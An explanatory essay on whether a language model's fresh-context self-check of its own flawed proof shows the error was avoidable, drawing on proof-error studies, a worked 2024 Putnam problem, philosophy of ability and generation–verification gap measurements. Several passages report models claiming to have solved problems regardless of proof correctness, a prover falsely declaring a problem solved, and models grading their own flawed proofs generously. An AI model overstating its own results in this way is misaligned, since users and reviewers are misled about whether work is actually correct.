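# When a language model finds the flaw in its own proof: what a self-check in a fresh context shows about whether the error was avoidable

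## The question and a worked example

Some of the mathematical proofs that large language models write contain flaws. A flaw is a false step, a step that does not follow from earlier ones, or the omission of a case that the proof needs. Models rarely flag such proofs as doubtful. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that they almost always claimed to have solved the problems of the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, whether or not their proofs were correct. Yet if someone opens a new conversation, pastes in the problem and the finished proof, and asks whether the proof is correct, the same model will sometimes say no and name the step that fails. The question is what this shows about whether the model could have avoided the flaw when it wrote the proof.

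The flawed step can be very simple. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a minimal logical notation that a program can check line by line. In one proof, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, established "A16 or A15" and then concluded A15. That does not follow, because A16 could be true and A15 false. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 this inference on its own, the model consistently rejected it and gave the counterexample.

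Something similar happens with whole arguments. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes one run of a proof-search system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prover's output wrongly stated that the problem was solved and that a known bound was loose. A Gemini verifier given the attempt found fatal flaws in the construction behind both claims.

It is hard to say how common this is on research problems, but *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea. GPT models attempted 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and were allowed to answer "unresolved". They returned 125 proofs and counterexamples. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each one and rejected about 16% of them, or about twenty results that the first instance could have left unresolved. No expert judged those rejections, and some may have been false alarms.

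There are two opposing answers. One is that the model was evidently able to see the problem, so the flaw was a lapse that a better prompt or a second look would have prevented. The other is that judging a finished proof is a different task from producing one. A reader may see that a lemma lacks a proof without being able to prove it, and then the check only gives the user a reason to discard the proof. Much depends on what we hold fixed when we ask whether the model could have avoided the error, such as the prompt and the amount of working the model may do.

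The question applies to strong provers too. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Proofs in ordinary prose have no such safeguard, and the best systems still make mistakes in them. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the project's October 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the passing mark for correctness on seven out of ten problems.

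### Two runs of one model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given its context, which contains the instructions, the user's question, and what the model has written so far. The software then picks a token, usually by drawing at random according to those probabilities. For a problem q and a proof with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the probability of the whole proof is the product of p(x_t | q, x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all T tokens.

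Given the same problem, a language model can write a sound proof on one attempt and a flawed one on the next. Once it writes a false line, that line becomes part of the input for every line after it. The model cannot delete the false line and can only retract it in later text.

Most of the models discussed here are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long trace of their working before they answer. Users usually do not see this trace in full. In it, the model can try a step, find a problem and start again. A flaw in the final proof was therefore either left uncorrected in the trace or introduced when the model wrote up the result.

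The writing run is the run that produced the proof. In the checking run, the same model is asked, "Is this proof correct?" The checking run has a fresh context if its conversation contains the problem and the finished proof but none of the reasoning or dialogue that led to the proof. Both runs use the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so they differ in the text in the context, the task, and random sampling. The checker is still not independent of the prover, even in a fresh context. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports that separate calls to one model often missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs.

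### What the flaws look like

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, sorted the failures of ten reasoning models on 200 school and undergraduate problems into ten kinds. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, drew up a comparable list for university-level proofs, up to doctoral qualifying exams. Most of the kinds fit in a line:

- A false rule: from a < b and c < d, the proof concludes a − c < b − d. (Take 1 < 2 and 0 < 5.)
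- A weaker claim in place of the real one: the terms of a series tend to zero, so the series converges. (The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to zero, and the sum grows without limit.)
- Generalising from instances: the claim holds for n = 1, 3 and 5, so it holds for every n.
- Circularity: a proof that A implies B uses a premise that already assumes B.
- An unmet condition: the proof differentiates a function about which it has established only continuity.
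- A missing case: the proof treats functions that are always positive, always zero or always negative, and forgets those that change sign.
- A neglected endpoint: the proof calls √x differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1 without looking at 0, where it is not.
- A misreading: the problem concerns |x| > M, and the proof deals only with x > M.

Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction repairs. One of their examples is a model's proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The fifth step mixes up two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. The error in the ninth step is fatal because the proof shows that a shortest curve must be a circle if one exists, but never shows that one exists. A checker that reported only the sign error would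 have rejected the proof without finding the fatal error.

Flaws are also unevenly distributed across a proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees in an earlier round of First Proof repeatedly met solutions that worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls such proofs "fluently wrong", meaning that the argument depends on a few unjustified claims while the text around them is fine. Human readers miss these flaws as well. OpenAI first considered its model's proof of one research problem likely correct, but withdrew that judgement after outside mathematicians examined the proof (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

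### An equation from the 2024 Putnam

The Putnam is a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. Problem A1 of the 2024 paper asks for which positive integers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 alone. The proof below follows Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng, in *Solutions to the 85th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, with slightly different notation.

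For n = 1 an example is enough: a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 gives 2 + 6 = 8.

For larger n, suppose there is a solution. If some number greater than 1 divides a, b and c, dividing all three by it gives a smaller solution, because every term contains an nth power. So we can assume that a, b and c have no common factor. The plan is to reach a contradiction by showing that they must have one.

Take n ≥ 3 and look at odd and even. Since 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ is even, b is even; write b = 2r. Substituting and dividing by 2 gives

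aⁿ + 3·2ⁿ⁻¹·rⁿ = 2cⁿ.

The second term and the right-hand side are even, so a is even too; write a = 2s. Substituting and dividing by 2 once more gives

2ⁿ⁻¹·sⁿ + 3·2ⁿ⁻²·rⁿ = cⁿ.

Both terms on the left are even, so c is even. Now 2 divides all three numbers, which contradicts the assumption.

Where does this use n ≥ 3? The first two steps do not need it. Ruitenburg, in *Putnam 2024 A1*, carries them out for every n ≥ 2, since 2ⁿ⁻¹ is already even there. Only the last step needs more, because it relies on the factor 2ⁿ⁻². At n = 2 that factor is 1, and the equation reads

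2s² + 3r² = c².

If r is odd, the left side and c are both odd, so there is no contradiction. Two thirds of the parity argument works at n = 2, and the rest fails because of a single exponent.

The case n = 2 therefore needs a different argument, which uses remainders on division by 3. In 2a² + 3b² = 4c², the term 3b² is divisible by 3, so 4c² − 2a² is too, and hence so is a² + c². A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3, so the sum of two squares is divisible by 3 only if both squares are. Hence 3 divides a and c. Then 9 divides 2a² and 4c², so 9 divides 3b², and 3 divides b. The three numbers share the factor 3, which is again a contradiction, and this completes the proof.

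### Full marks for a missing case

The blog Lemmata tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 set to high effort, on this problem. The model made the parity argument and asserted that it covers every n ≥ 2. Its final answer, n = 1, was right, but the proof was invalid because nothing in it works for n = 2. A grader who checked only the answer would have missed the error.

The blogger then posed the problem for n = 2 alone, and o3-mini-high produced the correct argument using remainders mod 3. So the model could produce the missing piece, at least once the question pointed to the case that needed it.

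The blogger then gave o3-mini-high the problem and its own flawed solution in a new chat, described the solution as a contestant's, and asked what score it would receive. The model awarded full marks in all four tries. DeepSeek's R1, given the same prompt and solution, identified the flaw in two of four tries.

The reverse test suggests that o3-mini-high was not simply a soft grader. R1's own answer to the problem was inadequate because it lacked detail, yet R1 gave it a near-perfect score all four times, while o3-mini-high objected to it all four times. The two tests are not equally hard, though, because it is easier to notice that a proof is missing most of its detail than that it has a wrong exponent range. In a further trial, the blogger gave o3-mini-high the correct criticism of the flawed proof and asked how well two gradings matched it. The model could then tell which grading had found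 the flaw, rating R1's successful critique at 3.75 out of 4 on average and its own earlier praise at 1.

This anecdote covers one problem and two models that were new in early 2025. The four perfect scores do not show that o3-mini-high could never have caught the error, since a checker that finds a flaw three times in ten will miss it four times in a row about a quarter of the time. The contrast with R1 is also weak evidence, because if two of eight gradings find the flaw, both will be R1's about one time in five by chance alone. The prompt also asked for a score, which encourages a search for errors less than a request to look for a mistake would.

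The example shows only that a model may fail to notice that a step is missing even when it can do the step itself. The model could write the argument for n = 2, but it accepted a proof that lacked one. GPT-5.2's inference from "A16 or A15" to A15 shows the opposite failure, since the model could reject the step but wrote it anyway.

Larger studies give similar results. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. Each model judged between 58 and 161 of its own steps and rejected all of them. Because every step was invalid, a model that always answered "no" would have scored just as well, but the models also supplied counterexamples, which makes that explanation unlikely.

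Kong and colleagues compared the errors that GPT-5.5 made when writing proofs with those it missed when checking them. Faulty reasoning or incomplete structure accounted for 28 of its 94 failed proofs. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 99 had faults of those two kinds. They conclude that a model that can avoid an error when writing may not detect the same error in another proof. However, the proofs it checked had their own mix of flaws, which may explain some of the contrast.

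## What it means that a model could have avoided an error

Someone who says that a model could have avoided an error in a proof may be making any of four claims:

- Recognition: the model, as trained, has the knowledge to tell that the step is false.
- A better step: under another prompt, with the same budget of working, it would have written a sound step at that point.
- A correct proof: it could have completed a proof of the whole statement.
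- Abstention: it could have said that it had found no complete proof.

Suppose, for example, that a user asks a model to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The model adapts Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes. It multiplies the first few primes together and looks at the numbers one below and one above the product. None of the primes in the product divides either number, so the model concludes that both are prime. Because it can start with any number of primes, it also concludes that there are infinitely many twin primes.

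The step works for 2 × 3 = 6, which gives 5 and 7, and for 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which gives 29 and 31. It fails for 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, because 209 = 11 × 19.

A model that can factor 209 knows enough to reject the step. It could also have replaced it with a sound one, that every prime factor of the two numbers is larger than the primes in the product. But this does not give a pair of twin primes, so the proof would stop there. Mathematicians have searched for a proof of the conjecture for well over a century, and being able to factor 209 does not help find one. If the model cannot find a proof either, it could still have avoided the error by saying that it has none.

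In the Putnam example, recognition was what failed.

Whether a model abstains depends partly on its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates capabilities, of which more is always better, from propensities, which are systematic tendencies that do harm when they are too strong or too weak. A model that answers "no complete proof" to every problem avoids writing flawed proofs but also proves nothing. Saying that a model could have abstained on a problem is therefore useful only if it could have done so while still answering the problems it can solve, which requires some way to tell them apart.

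### The argument from the self-check

The case for calling the error avoidable has three premises:

1. The checking run recognised the flaw, and did not merely voice suspicion.
2. It had no information or resources that the writing run lacked.
3. What a model can recognise when checking, it could have used when writing.

Therefore the error was not due to a capability limit, meaning that the model, as trained, could have done better under some reasonable prompt and budget.

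The first premise is false if the checker would have objected to any proof, sound or not, or if it objected to a harmless step and missed the one that fails. It is also false if the objection is so general ("this needs more justification") that it fits almost any argument. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a test of what a model's output is directed at, and it applies well here. The output should change when the input changes in a relevant way and stay the same when the input changes in an irrelevant way. In the twin prime proof, the objection should stay at the same step when the variables are renamed. If "both are prime" is replaced with the true statement about prime factors, the objection should move to the next line, where the twin primes no longer follow.

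Read strictly, the second premise is always false. The checking run is given a finished proof, which the writing run had to produce. It is also asked whether the proof is correct, and it can use its whole budget for criticism. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses "assistance" for a change in the input that lets an unchanged system reach a result with less work. Its example is a prompt that names the faulty function in a program but doesn't give the fix. Isolating a step is the same kind of assistance. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had already found the inference from "A16 or A15" to A15 when they showed it to GPT-5.2 in isolation.

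A weaker premise, that the checking run had no information about the flaw that the writing run could not have had, is easier to defend. It is false if the user points to the flawed step or mentions that a referee rejected the proof, or if only the checker can run code.

While writing the proof, the model could examine the false step only after producing it. A successful check is therefore more direct evidence that the model could have retracted the step than that it could have avoided writing it.

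The third premise is the least secure. It fails if recognizing the flaw takes more work than the writing run could do. A checker tests only the steps of one finished proof, while a writer that applied the same test throughout would have to test every step it considered, including those on routes it later dropped. If it considers five candidates for each step it keeps, it does five times as much testing as the checker.

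The premise also fails if the model has no use for what it recognises. In the twin prime case, the model can use the factors of 209 only to withdraw the proof. Whether it could have "done better" then depends on whether abstaining counts as doing better. If it does, the argument holds once the model can use what it recognises while writing. If only a correct proof counts, the argument also needs the premise that the model could have repaired the proof it rejected, and a check that merely rejects the proof doesn't support that premise.

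### What it takes to have a capability

A single success does not establish a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. She was able to roll a six only in the thin sense that she did it, because she had no control over the result. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. It could output any proof by chance, but it would be absurd to say it has the ability to prove theorems.

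The obvious remedy is to require reliability, so that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and way of sampling. Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners have this in mind, but they object that reliable success can be a coincidence. A model told to answer 57 to everything will be right about 23 + 34 every time without doing any addition.

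By their own definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across problems when its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They call producing such output "trying", in quotation marks, and do not claim that a model has a will. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the definition in its account of what evaluations measure.

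To judge whether a flawed proof was avoidable, we would give the model many problems of the same kind and measure what share of its proofs are correct, excluding outputs that don't attempt a proof, such as refusals. If some reasonable prompt makes that share high, the model can prove statements of this kind, and the flawed proof was a lapse.

Harding and Sharadin define general abilities, but a user with a flawed proof wants to know whether the model could have avoided the error on that line in that run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She has the general ability to sink such putts, but one can still deny that she had the specific ability to sink this one at that moment.

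In the strictest sense, that run could not have gone differently. As Sunehag points out, the weights, the prompt, the random seed and the numerical operations together determine everything a model writes. To claim that the model could have avoided the flaw, one has to let at least one of them vary. The philosopher Romy Jaster's "success view", which the encyclopedia also describes, explicitly allows for such variation when judging people's abilities. On this view, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. For a model, most of the dispute is about which situations are relevant: the same prompt with a new seed, a different prompt, or a longer budget.

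Definitions based on what an agent would do if it tried also leave out whether it could try, which matters for abstention. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a person with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, who would take one if he chose to but cannot bring himself to choose to. Similarly, a model might correctly report that it has no proof whenever it sets out to assess its own attempt, but have almost no tendency to make that assessment because of its training.

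Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. We could estimate whether abstention was available by adding up the probabilities of all answers that amount to "I have no complete proof". If the total is close to zero under every reasonable prompt, the model could not in practice have abstained, even if it had the knowledge to see the flaw.

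Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers a different approach, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed for psychological tests. On this approach, a concept such as "reasoning ability" gets its content from a network of lawlike links to other concepts and to things we can observe. The third premise of the self-check argument is a proposed link of this kind, between judging steps and writing them. The approach therefore requires separate evidence for the link, because we cannot infer it from the meaning of the word "capability".

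### Which prompts and how much computation

If an error counts as avoidable whenever some prompt would have led the model to a correct proof, then every error is avoidable, since the prompt could contain the proof. Harding and Sharadin's condition rules out such a prompt, because copying would best explain the output. Hints are harder to rule out. Adding "Treat n = 2 separately" to the prompt might well have fixed the Putnam proof, but whoever writes that hint has already found the flaw.

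When judging whether a model could have avoided an error, it is sensible to count only prompts that someone could have written without knowing where the flaw was. "Test each general claim on small cases before you rely on it" is such a prompt, and it would have exposed the false step about twin primes if the model had kept testing as far as 210 instead of stopping after two cases that held.

Whether an error was avoidable also depends on what the person using the model can change. Harding and Sharadin note that users of a commercial chat service can usually change only the prompt, while the developer controls everything else. An error that the developer could have prevented with other settings may therefore have been unavoidable for any user.

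The budget needs a limit for a similar reason. With unlimited computation, even a very simple program can prove any theorem that has a proof in a formal language, by listing every possible text in that language and running a proof checker on each.

Sunehag builds the limit into his definition of knowing how to do something. Take a task and a required level of performance, and let w(λ) be the least work with which the system can reach that level when it receives extra input of length at most λ. The system knows how to do the task, relative to a budget b, if

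w(λ) ≤ b.

A model may be able to prove a theorem with a million tokens of working but not with ten thousand. The bound λ limits the length of any hints but not how much a short hint reveals, so the rule about prompts is still necessary.

Repeated attempts use up the budget as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability θ, the number of attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability α is

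k = ⌈log(1 − α) / log(1 − θ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model that proves a theorem one time in ten needs seven attempts for an even chance of a correct proof and 22 for a nine-in-ten chance. Something must also pick out the correct attempt from the others, and that takes work too.

Whether the work of checking counts depends on what we include in the system. If the system is the model alone, the checking run is a separate event. If the system is a workflow that writes, checks and revises proofs, checking is part of how it produces them, and the user never sees a flaw that it catches and repairs. So the workflow could have avoided some errors that a single run could not.

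Sunehag cites OpenAI's report from September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, using about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. This shows what the agents could do together with that budget, but it is poor evidence of what one agent could have done in one answer.

To test whether the model could have avoided the error, a natural choice is to let it write the proof with as many tokens as the original writing run and the self-check used together, since the user has used that many by the time the flaw is found. If the model still writes the flawed proof with this larger limit and an instruction to check its work, the claim that it could have avoided the error is much weaker.

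### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without the word "knowledge" so that it can apply to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

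The two can come apart in both directions, as when one student passes by cheating and another fails through nerves. Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways in which a model may fail at something it has the competence to do:

- The test demands something extra. Some models do worse when a prompt asks which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers simply compare the probabilities that the models give to the sentences.
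- The model has too little computation. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about glow sticks that did not fit into jars "because the ____ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few internal iterations and "glow sticks" after more.
- Another process interferes. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face) can learn a general method and still give wrong answers, because answers they memorised earlier get in the way.

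A false step in a proof could have any of these causes, and if it did, the model had the competence to avoid it. But such an explanation must be good, not merely possible. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has it. A successful self-check supports one such explanation, that the model had the knowledge to avoid the error. However, it is a single test, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing one test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not disprove it.

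*Position* (2025) describes a simple model from educational testing, the cognitive diagnostic model, which accounts for how someone with all the necessary skills can still make a mistake. The model lists the skills that each question requires. A test-taker who has mastered all of them answers question i correctly with probability 1 − sᵢ, where sᵢ is the rate of slips. One who lacks a required skill still answers correctly with probability gᵢ, the rate of lucky guesses.

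Suppose we treat each step of a proof as a separate question, and a model has every skill the proof requires but makes a mistake on one step in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, the model completes a 100-step proof without a flaw with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each mistake was avoidable on its own, yet most of the proofs contain at least one. If no reasonable prompt or budget lowers the error rate, the model can't reliably write such proofs, even though it is capable of each step. We can therefore be right to infer from a self-check that the error in one step was avoidable, but wrong to infer that the model could reliably have written the whole proof correctly.

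Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if it does, a model's competence is in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance is in how it responds to prompts. This works well for grammar, where a competent model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", but less well for proofs. The probability that a model writes a false step and the probability that it answers "no" when asked whether that step is correct are conditional on different texts, so they can conflict, and it is then unclear which of them is the model's competence.

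### Mistakes and errors in language teaching

Language teachers have long had to decide whether a wrong sentence shows that a student does not know a rule. Corder (1967), in *The significance of learner's errors*, observed that adults constantly make slips in their own language because of memory lapses, tiredness or strong emotion. They usually notice at once and can correct themselves with "more or less complete assurance". He called these unsystematic failures of performance "mistakes". He used "error" for a systematic failure that reveals the learner's transitional competence, meaning the rules the learner is following at that stage.

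Corder admitted that telling mistakes from errors is difficult. Later writers on language teaching often used self-correction as the test. Learners who can correct themselves once someone draws attention to the problem have made a mistake, while those who need new information have made an error. The argument from the self-check has the same form, with a fresh conversation replacing the teacher's prompt.

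But the test that follows most directly from Corder's definition is consistency. Georgia Tech's *Errors and Mistakes* gives the example of a student who says "I get lost coming to class" where "got" is correct. To classify it, a teacher would ask whether the student ever uses "got" correctly, and whether the wrong form is part of a pattern or an exception.

These two tests can give different results. Suppose a model writes the same false step in twenty attempts out of twenty but rejects it every time in a fresh conversation. The step is an error by the test of consistency, but it looks like a mistake by the test of self-correction. It would be odd to call it a random lapse or to say that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Running the original problem again therefore shows how consistently the model makes the false step, which the check does not.

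The comparison with learners is imperfect in other ways. A language model does not get tired or upset, although random sampling can also produce unsystematic slips. A learner who corrects herself remembers what she meant to say, while a model checking its proof in a fresh context has only the finished text. A learner who notices a grammar mistake also usually knows how to fix it, for example by changing "get" to "got". A model that rejects a lemma may need a new idea to replace it, or a different proof of the lemma's conclusion.

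## Whether checking a proof is easier than writing one

When a model finds a flaw in its own proof, this shows the error was avoidable only if the model could have used, while writing, whatever it can recognise when checking. People often recognise things they could not have produced, and language models may be similar. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges or selects solutions and how well it produces them. If that gap is large for proofs, a model will often find real flaws in proofs it could not have written correctly.

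### Finding a solution and checking one

The theory of computation gives one reason to expect that checking a proof is easier than writing one. Suppose we have a map of towns and roads and want a route that visits every town exactly once and returns to its start, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. We can check a proposed route quickly by confirming that each town appears once and that a road joins it to the next. Finding a route is much harder, and for every known method the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of towns. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and the class of problems that are quick to solve P. Most believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

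Formal proofs fit this pattern well because software can check them quickly, while finding one of limited length is much like searching for a route.

The other reason is that recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it. Someone who cannot recall a classmate's name may still pick it out of a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) treats this factual gap separately from the computational one because they have different causes. Writing a proof requires both recalling the right theorems and searching for a way to combine them.

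The claim that checking is easier than writing fits proofs in ordinary prose less well, because they leave out steps. To be sure of a line like "it is easy to see that f is bounded", a checker has to prove that f is bounded. The more a proof omits, the more the checker has to prove. If the whole proof reads "this follows by standard arguments", confirming it is as hard as proving the theorem.

Rejecting a proof can also require a search. The false step about twin primes holds in the first cases a reader would try, and the reader finds the counterexample only after reaching 210 and factoring 209. A checker can instead object that a step needs more detail, which requires no mathematics, but then the verdict depends on how much a proof may leave out.

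For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges with experience of olympiad-level mathematics, gave them written rules on acceptable omissions, and collected their verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs by language models. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so checking is not routine even for experts with clear rules.

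### How researchers measure the gap

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give a simple formal definition. Let Acc_gen be the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Now let the model write n candidate solutions to each problem, and let some rule select one of them. The rule could be the model's own judgement or a majority vote. Acc_ver(n) is the share of problems on which the selected solution is correct. The gap is positive if

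Acc_ver(n) > Acc_gen.

Suppose a model has an even chance of writing a sound proof for each of 100 problems, so Acc_gen is 50%. If it writes two proofs for each problem, we expect both to be sound on 25 problems, both to be flawed on 25, and one of each on the remaining 50.

The model then checks every proof. It rejects 80% of the flawed proofs (its hit rate) and 20% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). We take the proof it accepts, and toss a coin if it accepts both or neither. Selection matters only on the 50 mixed problems:

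- With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the model accepts the sound proof and rejects the flawed one.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, it does the reverse.
- Otherwise it gives both proofs the same verdict, and the coin picks the sound one half the time, which adds 0.16.

The model therefore ends up with the sound proof on 80% of the mixed problems, or 40 of them. Adding the 25 problems on which both proofs are sound makes Acc_ver(2) 65%, and the gap is 15 percentage points.

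In general, if each proof is sound with probability p, and the checker has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f and judges the two proofs independently, then

Acc_ver(2) − Acc_gen = p(1 − p)(h − f).

The gap is zero if the checker rejects sound proofs as often as flawed ones, and negative if it rejects sound proofs more often. It is also zero when p = 0, because even a perfect checker can only reject every attempt if the model never solves the problem. A positive gap is therefore evidence about problems that the model sometimes solves, not about whether it could have proved a statement on which it always fails.

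Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same name for a different quantity. Their gap is coverage, the share of problems on which at least one candidate is correct, minus the share on which the selected candidate is correct. In the example, coverage is 75% and their gap is 10 points. A better checker makes the gap of Shafayat and colleagues larger and this one smaller, so a "large gap" can mean that checking works well or badly, depending on the definition.

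Coverage alone can also be misleading. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that coverage keeps rising as a model makes more attempts, but past some point further attempts only increase confidence in a wrong selection.

The difference between the definitions matters for a result that seems to show models check worse than they write. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but when the model had to choose among its own answers, it was right on only 41.9%.

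The 54.7% is coverage, which is the score a perfect checker would get. Falling short of it shows that GPT-5.4-mini is an imperfect checker, but to learn whether its checking helped, we have to compare 41.9% with the accuracy of a single attempt. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of its "sampling headroom". If this means the distance from single-attempt accuracy s to coverage, then

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36,

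which gives s ≈ 34.7. By choosing among its answers, the model gained about seven points over a single attempt. Its gap is positive in the sense of Shafayat and colleagues, although the study's title suggests the opposite.

Jain also found that the shortfall was larger for the model that was better at generating answers. A more capable outside checker improved selection by 3.5 points and a weaker one reduced it by 2.3, which on 86 problems is a gain of three problems and a loss of two. The test also uses numerical answers, and a model can pick the right number without noticing the errors in the reasoning behind the others.

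### Choosing among proofs and judging one

In a self-check, the model judges a single proof, whereas Acc_ver measures how well it chooses among several. Choosing can be easier, because the model only has to pick the best proof, without deciding whether it is good enough.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested both separate labelling and pairwise comparison on real proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems, and a single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Accuracy rose to 36% when o4-mini labelled each proof correct or incorrect separately and the researchers took one it had accepted. It rose to 47% when o4-mini compared the proofs in pairs and the researchers took the one that did best. The candidate proofs were the same in both cases, so o4-mini could often tell which of two proofs was better even though labelling them separately did not lead it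 to the better one. Results from selection may therefore overstate how well models check their own proofs.

The strongest models are good at judging single proofs. The researchers gave several models 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5's verdict was right on 89.3% of the 292, close to the rate at which two human judges agreed, and o4-mini's was right on 83.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by calling every proof flawed.

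Four models served as both writers and judges, and three of them were least accurate on their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, but at least 84.8% of those by each of the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so they were not unusually hard to judge. Models may be less accurate on their own proofs partly because they often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, a tendency described in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which covers 37 models.

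### When checking does not help

The early evidence was much less encouraging. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, experimented with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on tasks where a simple program can tell whether a solution is right:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.
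- Blocksworld: plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a required order.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning task with the meaningful words replaced.

In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was correct. If GPT-4 judged it incorrect, the researchers added the criticism to the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they also repeated the original prompt without any criticism until a program confirmed a solution, up to 15 times.

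| Task | One attempt | Self-critique loop | Repeated attempts, checked by a program | Wrong solutions GPT-4 rejected | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 89.6% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 81.4% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected more than nine in ten wrong solutions, but it rejected correct ones slightly more often, so its objections to wrong solutions don't show that it could recognise the errors. Its criticisms often mentioned links that were not in the network. The self-checking loop therefore replaced good colourings with worse ones. It beat a single attempt only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected few correct plans.

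Graph colouring is a textbook example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, since a program can check a colouring by looking at each link once. GPT-4 was not running such a program, and Stechly and colleagues argue that if a language model works mostly by retrieving patterns from its training text, the computational difficulty of a task should hardly affect how well the model does. The results for GPT-5 and o4-mini on proofs show that later reasoning models are far better checkers than this GPT-4 was, so the experiment does not indicate how well current models perform. But it does show that checking can be hard for a language model even when it is easy for a conventional program.

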